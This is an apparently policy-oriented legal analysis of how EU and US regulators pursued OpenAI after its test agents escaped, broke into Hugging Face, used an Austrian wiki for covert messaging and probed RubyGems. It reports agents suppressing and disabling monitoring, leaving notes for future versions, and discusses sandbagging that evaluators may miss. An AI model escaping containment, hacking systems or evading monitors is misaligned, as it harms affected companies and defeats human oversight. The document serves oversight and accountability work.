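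The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would very likely have covered the break-in, either as autonomous action by a model or as a critical failure of technical controls. This version also required increased risk, which OpenAI would have had trouble denying after its "warning shot" statement.

### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The first issue under Article 55 is whether the harm was serious enough. Nobody died, and there was no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face restored its systems. The remaining grounds are serious harm to property, which is debatable, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last could apply if the private data that the agents obtained included personal data about people in the EU. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.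 Counted from 20 July, that deadline was 25 July.

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, the AI Office heard from OpenAI by 21 July. The office could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

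The report does not settle whether the law required reporting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. A developer can therefore report as a precaution without giving up its legal arguments.

### The dispute over unreleased models

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the Hugging Face incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the duties in Article 55 apply to developers of models already on the market.

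Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. In comments to Euronews that Bot Mutiny reproduced, he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. The Act's wording supports this view. A developer's own use of a system in the EU can count as putting it into service, but only if the use is for the system's intended purpose, and breaking into another company was not the purpose of OpenAI's test.

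The simplest argument against applying the exemption is that it covers activity before a model reaches the market, and one of the models was already on sale. DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. By OpenAI's account, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A defender of OpenAI could answer that the company was testing a special configuration of Sol with fewer safeguards, and that the research model did most of the damage.

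The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were operating in the real world when they worked on Hugging Face's live servers, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data. That seems to describe something a company plans, so it doesn't fit an escape well.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model inside the company, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act, supports arguments on both sides. It says the duties should not cover models used before market placement solely for research, development and prototyping. But it exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if, among other conditions, people's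 rights are unaffected, and it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it is less convincing as support for reading the existing rule this way, since Article 2(8) depends on what the company has done with the model and does not mention where the damage falls.

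Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption were that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that reach the real world.

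*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, largely because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would rest on the Commission's reading of internal use, which no court has tested.

### The Austrian wiki

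Six weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, Reuters revealed that the company's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a discussion wiki for programmers from Graz in Austria. Most reports called the wiki German because of its language. The agents had used it to pass messages to one another for two months in the spring, leaving about 18,000 posts. Independent researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity.

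Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, after the Reuters story. The company had treated it as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode does not fit neatly into either the Code's category for security breaches or its category for serious harm.

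On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent a report about the hijacked site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. It is unclear why the accounts conflict, but the first has more support because AFP also quoted the spokesperson confirming that the Commission had received an incident report (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*).

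Whether the report was on time depends on when OpenAI sent it, which the Commission would not disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the one detail that determines whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so the report was not necessarily late just because the takeover happened in the spring. But OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover for weeks before the company said anything in public. If the five-day deadline for security breaches applied and OpenAI reported only when the story broke, the report was late. However, nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so OpenAI could argue that this was not a serious incident and that its report was voluntary, with no deadline.

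A third case suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. On 11 September, security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for flaws to exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

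### Other breakouts and the calls for mandatory disclosure

Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models ten days after OpenAI's admission (Fortune, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web. The EU's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, later raised the concern that many more may go unreported.

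Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was among the first to ask for a change. He saw "no malicious intent" in the hack, but in July he called for "radical transparency", including the release of details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 3 August he called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

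Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the act, and critics quickly pointed out that it had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found OpenAI's account of its own support "a little funny" but welcomed the specific proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit offered a more cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

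These criticisms concern OpenAI's motives, and the proposal could still be good. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where agents got past another company's security controls and reached confidential information. It would probably not have covered the wiki, because anyone could edit that site and the agents had no security controls to bypass or confidential information to find.

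## Demanding documents and answers from a developer

No US state law required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the two companies and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. Officials who want to know more have to demand documents and answers. By October 2026, OpenAI had received a request for information under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act and subpoenas from state attorneys general.

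### How a request under Article 91 works

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose AI model, even if nothing has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the documents that Articles 53 and 55 already require developers to write, such as technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model. It also covers "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

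Because the information must be "necessary", the Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask about matters the Act does not regulate. It can ask how a developer guards the weights of a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the developer to protect them. A developer could cite the exemption for unreleased models to withhold answers about an internal test. The Commission would reply that it cannot tell whether the exemption applies until it knows which models took part and what they did outside the company. The Commission's position seems stronger, at least while it is only asking questions.

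Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. This can help officials ask for the right things, since the company's engineers know what its logs record and an official may not. But the office does not have to offer a dialogue, and a developer cannot use the lack of one as a reason to refuse to answer.

The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Commission may do so if the panel's experts can justify needing it for their own work.

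Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Stating the purpose protects the developer, which can then check whether the questions go beyond it.

The Commission decides how long a developer has to answer a request. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set no fixed number of days, but a developer can ask for more time by giving reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm its investigation.

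Under the same rules, a company must submit its answers digitally with a qualified electronic signature. They count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them, so a company that files at the last minute could miss its deadline. A file that won't open or contains malware counts as not received, although the Commission must give the sender a chance to fix it.

Either the people who can legally act for the developer or its EU representative must supply the answers. Lawyers may answer on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for their answers and could be fined if they are misleading.

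### What follows a wrong or late answer

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for AI developers, reports that the AI Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the term "simple request" for one that a company may leave unanswered, whereas the company must reply to a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction. It states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", so a company that treated the first letters as optional would be taking a risk.

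In practice, a developer that doesn't answer a request will probably get a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a new request, and a company that ignores the second request faces a fine.

A false answer may cause a developer more trouble than a late one, because the Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for a given breach. Each request for information about the breach restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and an invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts it.

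The Commission can do all of this before it opens formal proceedings. A developer that receives a request is not yet accused of anything.

### Why the AI Office prefers to talk first

Under the Commission's published guidance, informal "technical compliance dialogues" come before all these steps. A developer can take part in them without facing a formal demand, and Article 91 does not provide for them as it does for structured dialogues. Mätzler, who saw this period from the developers' side, calls the office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative".

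The office has practical reasons for working this way. A conversation with engineers can clear up in an hour what might take weeks by letter, and the office is short of staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

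The drawback of an informal talk is that the developer decides how much to reveal. The Commission tries to encourage cooperation by being more lenient with developers who cooperate. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, and warns other companies that they should expect to receive more requests and supply more detail. Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed.

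The first formal requests followed this pattern. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every developer because the office had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A developer that did not receive the questions may therefore simply have answered them already.

### The first requests, August 2026

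Reports of the first requests differ on when the Commission sent them and who received them. The dates are easier to reconcile. Mätzler gives 24 August, and in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Other coverage dates from 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

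Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while questions about safety and security went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Boursorama's *L'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) is less precise. It connects the requests sent to dozens of companies with the summer's "series of incidents", which could leave the impression that dozens of developers had to explain rogue agents.

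Mätzler describes a request for information in which developers of models with systemic risk get extra questions under Article 55. That fits Euractiv's account if the Commission sent a broad set of questions to many companies and added the safety questions for a few.

The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
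- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Before the powers took effect, Christoph asked whether the office would use information requests as routine supervision or wait for something to go wrong. Its first letters went out a month after OpenAI's disclosure, but they look like routine supervision because none of their subjects is a particular incident.

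The copyright questions came from a longer dispute. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model, and many had published only a sketchy one or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The formal request forced companies that had ignored the informal questions to answer or risk a fine.

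Mätzler also infers from the letters that the office now expects a developer to have checked whether its model is a general-purpose model and whether it carries systemic risk, written its documentation, and appointed a representative. The developer should also have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet the same requirements.

### The autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The questions about the summer's break-ins came later. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies, according to Cornelißen. The Commission had made a formal demand by 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that it had required information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems.

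Virkkunen's statement in mid-October did not clearly distinguish the two rounds of requests. Bot Mutiny quotes her as telling a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which are the subjects of the August letters. Euronews, which first reported the speech, connected the requests to the two companies' incidents. The most likely explanation is that the Commission sent general questions in August and questions about the incidents in early October, and that she was describing the first set while reporters were asking about the second.

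The October requests asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) summarised Bloomberg's report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In late November, Uuk (2026) relayed a fuller list of questions from a Commission spokesperson in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk calls this "additional information", so some of these questions may have followed up on the October requests.

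The question about the number of incidents is probably the most useful on the list. OpenAI had classed the takeover of the Austrian wiki as misalignment rather than a security incident. If the question covers all incidents, the company can less easily leave out an event because of how it was classified, although the company still decides what counts as an incident unless the request defines the word.

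At the start of December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the companies as under investigation. That description is fair in the ordinary sense of "investigation", but the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information".

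If proceedings open, they may be based more on the companies' preparation than on the break-ins themselves. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such a failure.

Some outsiders want the Commission to move faster. Uuk reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. Their point about verification is the stronger of the two, because officials can punish a company for a false answer only after discovering that it is false, and they can rarely tell that from the answer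 alone.

### How a state attorney general's subpoena works

An attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony before suing anyone. A judge does not normally have to approve it first, but the company can ask a court to narrow it.

The main difference between a subpoena and a duty to report is that an attorney general can use a subpoena to ask about an event that the developer has judged not reportable. A subpoena usually depends on a possible breach of some other law, most often one against deceiving consumers. It does not depend on how much computation went into a model or whether anybody was hurt.

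Alabama shows how far this reaches. It is not one of the three states with a frontier reporting law, but its attorney general was able to question OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, contains 16 requests about the July break-in and OpenAI's testing. ("Duces tecum" is the traditional name for a subpoena that orders someone to bring documents.) Among other things, Alabama demanded:

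- the identity of every employee, officer and agent involved in the break-in or the testing that led to it
- everything about how OpenAI discovered the break-in
- a detailed description of the safety measures in place during the tests, with the documents behind it
- all materials on the unreleased model
- documents on any other occasion when an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorisation
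- the identity of everyone at the company who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and all documents about those concerns

The subpoena also makes it harder to leave things out. OpenAI had to preserve anything relevant and tell the attorney general at once if it lost or destroyed a document. For a document that no longer existed, it had to say who destroyed it, when and why. If it withheld a document as legally privileged, such as advice from its lawyers, it had to list the date, author and recipients and give the reason. It had to send any further material that turned up later. Someone at the company also had to swear that the search was complete and that the answers were not "calculated to withhold information".

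OpenAI had 25 days, until 10 a.m. on 14 September, to produce all this. The request covered every document related to testing that involved about 1,200 agents, so the deadline was hardly realistic. It was probably an opening position, since companies and attorneys general usually negotiate over broad subpoenas.

The request for the names of employees who had raised concerns could help or harm those employees. It would lead investigators to the best-informed witnesses, but OpenAI would have to draw up the list, so it would know whose names it had given to the state.

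### The letter from fifteen states

Earlier in August, 15 attorneys general had written jointly to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they called on the company to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct. They also demanded that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, and stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show that such testing was safe.

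Besides Pennsylvania and Alabama, the signatories were Texas, Florida, South Carolina, Oklahoma, Missouri, Kansas, Nebraska, Iowa, Indiana, Montana, Idaho, Utah and Alaska. None of the 15 has a law like SB 53. The attorneys general relied instead on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they said OpenAI might have broken.

A letter like this cannot force a company to stop testing, because the attorneys general would need a court order for that. The demand to preserve evidence has more weight, because American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit. After receiving a letter from 15 attorneys general, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect one.

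Within weeks of the joint letter, Alabama backed its demand with a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it on 24 August as a follow-up to the letter. Each state can issue its own subpoena with its own questions and deadline, so OpenAI could face a heavy burden even if only some of the other signatories did the same.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". A year earlier, he had been one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring, under a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta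 investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. Bonta could therefore hold OpenAI to that agreement as well as to the general law.

On 30 September Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, which he made public the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of an investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, a wider scope than the Hugging Face break-in alone. California was not the first state to subpoena the company, according to the headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

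Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days later, on 16 November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit's central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the state's two arguments. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community. Bonta says the company's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The second is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

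California's own emergency office had already found that the break-in was not a critical safety incident, but neither argument requires the state to show that it was. A public nuisance can exist before anyone is injured, so Bonta can rely on the danger of what OpenAI was doing. But a court will have to decide whether a company's internal testing threatens the public the way older nuisances, such as a polluting factory, do.

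Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. In its complaint, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and not a case of a rogue AI surprising its makers, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes this passage and another that blames a culture of putting "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's own timeline partly supports the state's claim, since one of the company's teams knew in late May that an agent had reached the internet.

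The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from practices the court finds unlawful. An order to change its practices could give California some control over how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not provide.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answering the attorney general's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. (The plural "subpoenas" suggests that Bonta served at least one more than he announced.) If the allegations are right, California had received almost none of OpenAI's internal communications, which are the most likely source of evidence about what the company knew.

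This is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. Companies often answer a large subpoena in batches, starting with what is easiest to release, so a thin set of documents after 47 days does not prove that OpenAI was refusing to cooperate. The missing list of incidents is harder to excuse, because the company had been investigating its agents' behaviour since July and was presumably keeping such a list.

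OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In this statement, he did not directly answer the allegation about the subpoenas, and publishing reports is different from handing over the records behind them.

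Some of the evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's early October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cited OpenAI research, published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The lawsuit also gives the state another way to get what it says the subpoenas did not produce. In a civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can intervene if either side withholds information.

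### What each power obtains

Article 91 of the AI Act is better suited to learning how a whole industry works. The Commission can put the same questions to 30 developers and compare the answers, without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. It can also ask for documents that developers wrote only because the Act required them to. A company cannot produce a risk assessment in response to a subpoena if no law or policy led it to write one.

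A subpoena is better suited than an Article 91 request to finding out who knew what. Alabama asked for names, drafts, internal messages and records of employees' complaints, along with a sworn statement that nothing was missing. The Commission could probably ask for some of the same material where it bears on compliance, but Article 91 does not require a developer to answer under oath. An attorney general can generally also subpoena other people with evidence, such as a contractor or a former employee. Article 91 applies only to developers of general-purpose AI models, so the Commission could not use it to question Hugging Face as a victim.

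Officials need to learn that there is something to ask about before they can use either power. Alabama's subpoena defines the July break-in by referring to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, and one of its requests quotes a Reuters story about notes that an agent had left for future versions of itself. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, the attorney general probably would not have known to write the subpoena. The AI Office has tried to improve its chances of hearing about such incidents. Mätzler reports that, alongside its first requests, it opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

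## Obtaining access to a model in order to test it

Even a developer that answers every question honestly can only hand over the results of tests it has run. If nobody at the company checked whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, the company's documents will not contain the answer. Safety reports also leave out many of the choices behind their conclusions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions.

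Officials with access to a model can repeat a developer's test, try a harder version of it, or look for a danger the developer never considered. Testing is better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it enough time or the right tools.

### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models on two grounds. The office may check whether the developer of any such model is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. If a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the office may also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting documents. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states,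 but it does not need the board's consent.

If the Commission finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about the summer's break-ins insufficient, it can move to an evaluation on the compliance ground.

Article 92 singles out one trigger for a systemic-risk investigation, a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Issuing one requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The European Commission puts the panel's membership at 60, so a majority is 31 votes when all seats are filled.

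The AI Office can investigate without an alert, and it doesn't have to act on one. An alert would mainly strengthen its position, because a developer would find it harder to dismiss an evaluation as political if most of a panel of independent scientists had asked the Office to look at the model.

As with a request for information, the office may hold a structured dialogue first, in this case about the developer's internal testing and safeguards.

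### What each level of access reveals

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one piece of software send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, spells out what those means can include. It does not explain what each is for, but an evaluator might use them in these ways:

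| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | How the model responds to questions and tasks | Whether it can break into a practice network |
| Source code | How the software around the model works | Whether a filter for questions about biological weapons checks every request or only some |
| Model weights | What the model can do without its trained-in safeguards, and what happens inside it as it works | How much help a copy gives with a pathogen after evaluators retrain it to stop refusing |
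| Hosting infrastructure | How well the developer contains and protects the model | Whether an agent in a supposedly isolated test can reach the internet |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | How the model's behaviour depends on its circumstances | Whether an agent acts differently once evaluators remove the signs that it is in a test |
| Internal access, up to the level of employees | What the developer's own staff can see and do | Whether an internal version has abilities that the public version lacks |

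Evaluators with only API access can miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Access to weights would help, but researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal workings.

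Outside evaluators rarely get such deep access by asking. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree in good faith about what the code requires.

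The implementing regulation is more demanding. The Commission's decision must specify how and by when the developer must provide access, and may set minimum technical requirements such as speed. Without a minimum speed, a developer could technically comply but make the test impractical, because testing an agent properly can take thousands of runs. The developer must also remove any constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

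Unreleased models may be the hardest to get access to. Employees can use research prototypes, so employee-level access would seem to include them. But a developer could again cite the AI Act's exemption for unreleased models. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could examine GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model that caused most of the damage.

### Logging and the March draft

The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk supports this because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. But access logs also help a company detect theft, so switching them off while outsiders handle the weights removes one of its protections.

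The regulation allows this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The draft of 12 March 2026 would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" such logging, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final text has only "disable", which suggests that a developer can keep the system and turn it back on afterwards.

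PPC Land also reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to employee-level access. The association argued that the standard would vary between companies, and proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The final regulation keeps employee-level access but requires the access the Commission requests to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which gives developers part of what the association wanted. AI & Partners also complained that developers could not contest the terms of access before complying. The final regulation creates no procedure for doing so, although a developer can ask for more time.

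### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It normally finds them through a public call for expressions of interest, which it may also use to build a standing list of experts to choose from later without another competition. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use an EU procurement procedure. Because the AI Office has so few staff, it will probably need outside experts for any large evaluation.

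Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The Commission must therefore consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment.

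The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

The Future of Life Institute, for which Uuk wrote, made seven recommendations on the draft, and the Commission adopted part of one. The institute noted that the draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final text added this requirement. The institute also wanted to require the Commission to dismiss an expert whose independence was compromised, but the final text leaves this to the Commission's discretion.

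The Commission did not adopt the institute's proposal to bar experts from taking jobs with developers for 12 months after an appointment. Without such a rule, an expert might be lenient towards a future employer. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the institute suggested allowing people to come straight from a developer until August 2028, with stricter rules on past employment after that.

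Three of the institute's other recommendations also concerned testing. It wanted the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk, but the regulation sets no rule on length. It wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, but the regulation does not require this, so the public may never learn how a model performed. It also asked for an explicit right to test a model with and without its safeguards. The Commission can probably demand this anyway, because the list of types of access is open-ended and developers must give access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation. The final text also omits the remaining three recommendations, on emergency orders, periodic penalties and the anonymity of companies that complain about a developer.

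### Protecting confidential material

A frontier model's weights may be its developer's most valuable asset, and a copy stolen from an evaluator would be as dangerous as one stolen from the company. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether their security arrangements are adequate. The expert must maintain them throughout the appointment and is bound by the AI Act's confidentiality rules. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how evaluators could study a model's internals remotely, with safeguards to protect both the internals and the developer's data.

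More detailed rules apply to material the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. The Commission may ask the developer to identify its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or decides that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, the developer has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

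### How far the AI Office has got

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92, but it has begun work on a more ambitious form of testing. On 27 November it invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

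Embedded evaluators could learn things that a test of a finished model would miss. They might see a warning in an internal log, ask the responsible engineer about it and check whether anyone fixed the problem. The call suggests that they could also receive advance notice of new training methods, which would let them prepare tests before a model existed.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose which week the investigators could examine and could redact their report. The workshop will have to settle similar issues. The AI Office is asking how evaluators could widen an assessment once it has begun, who should resolve disputes about that, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay publication. It is also asking whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, since people who spend months inside a company may come to share its views.

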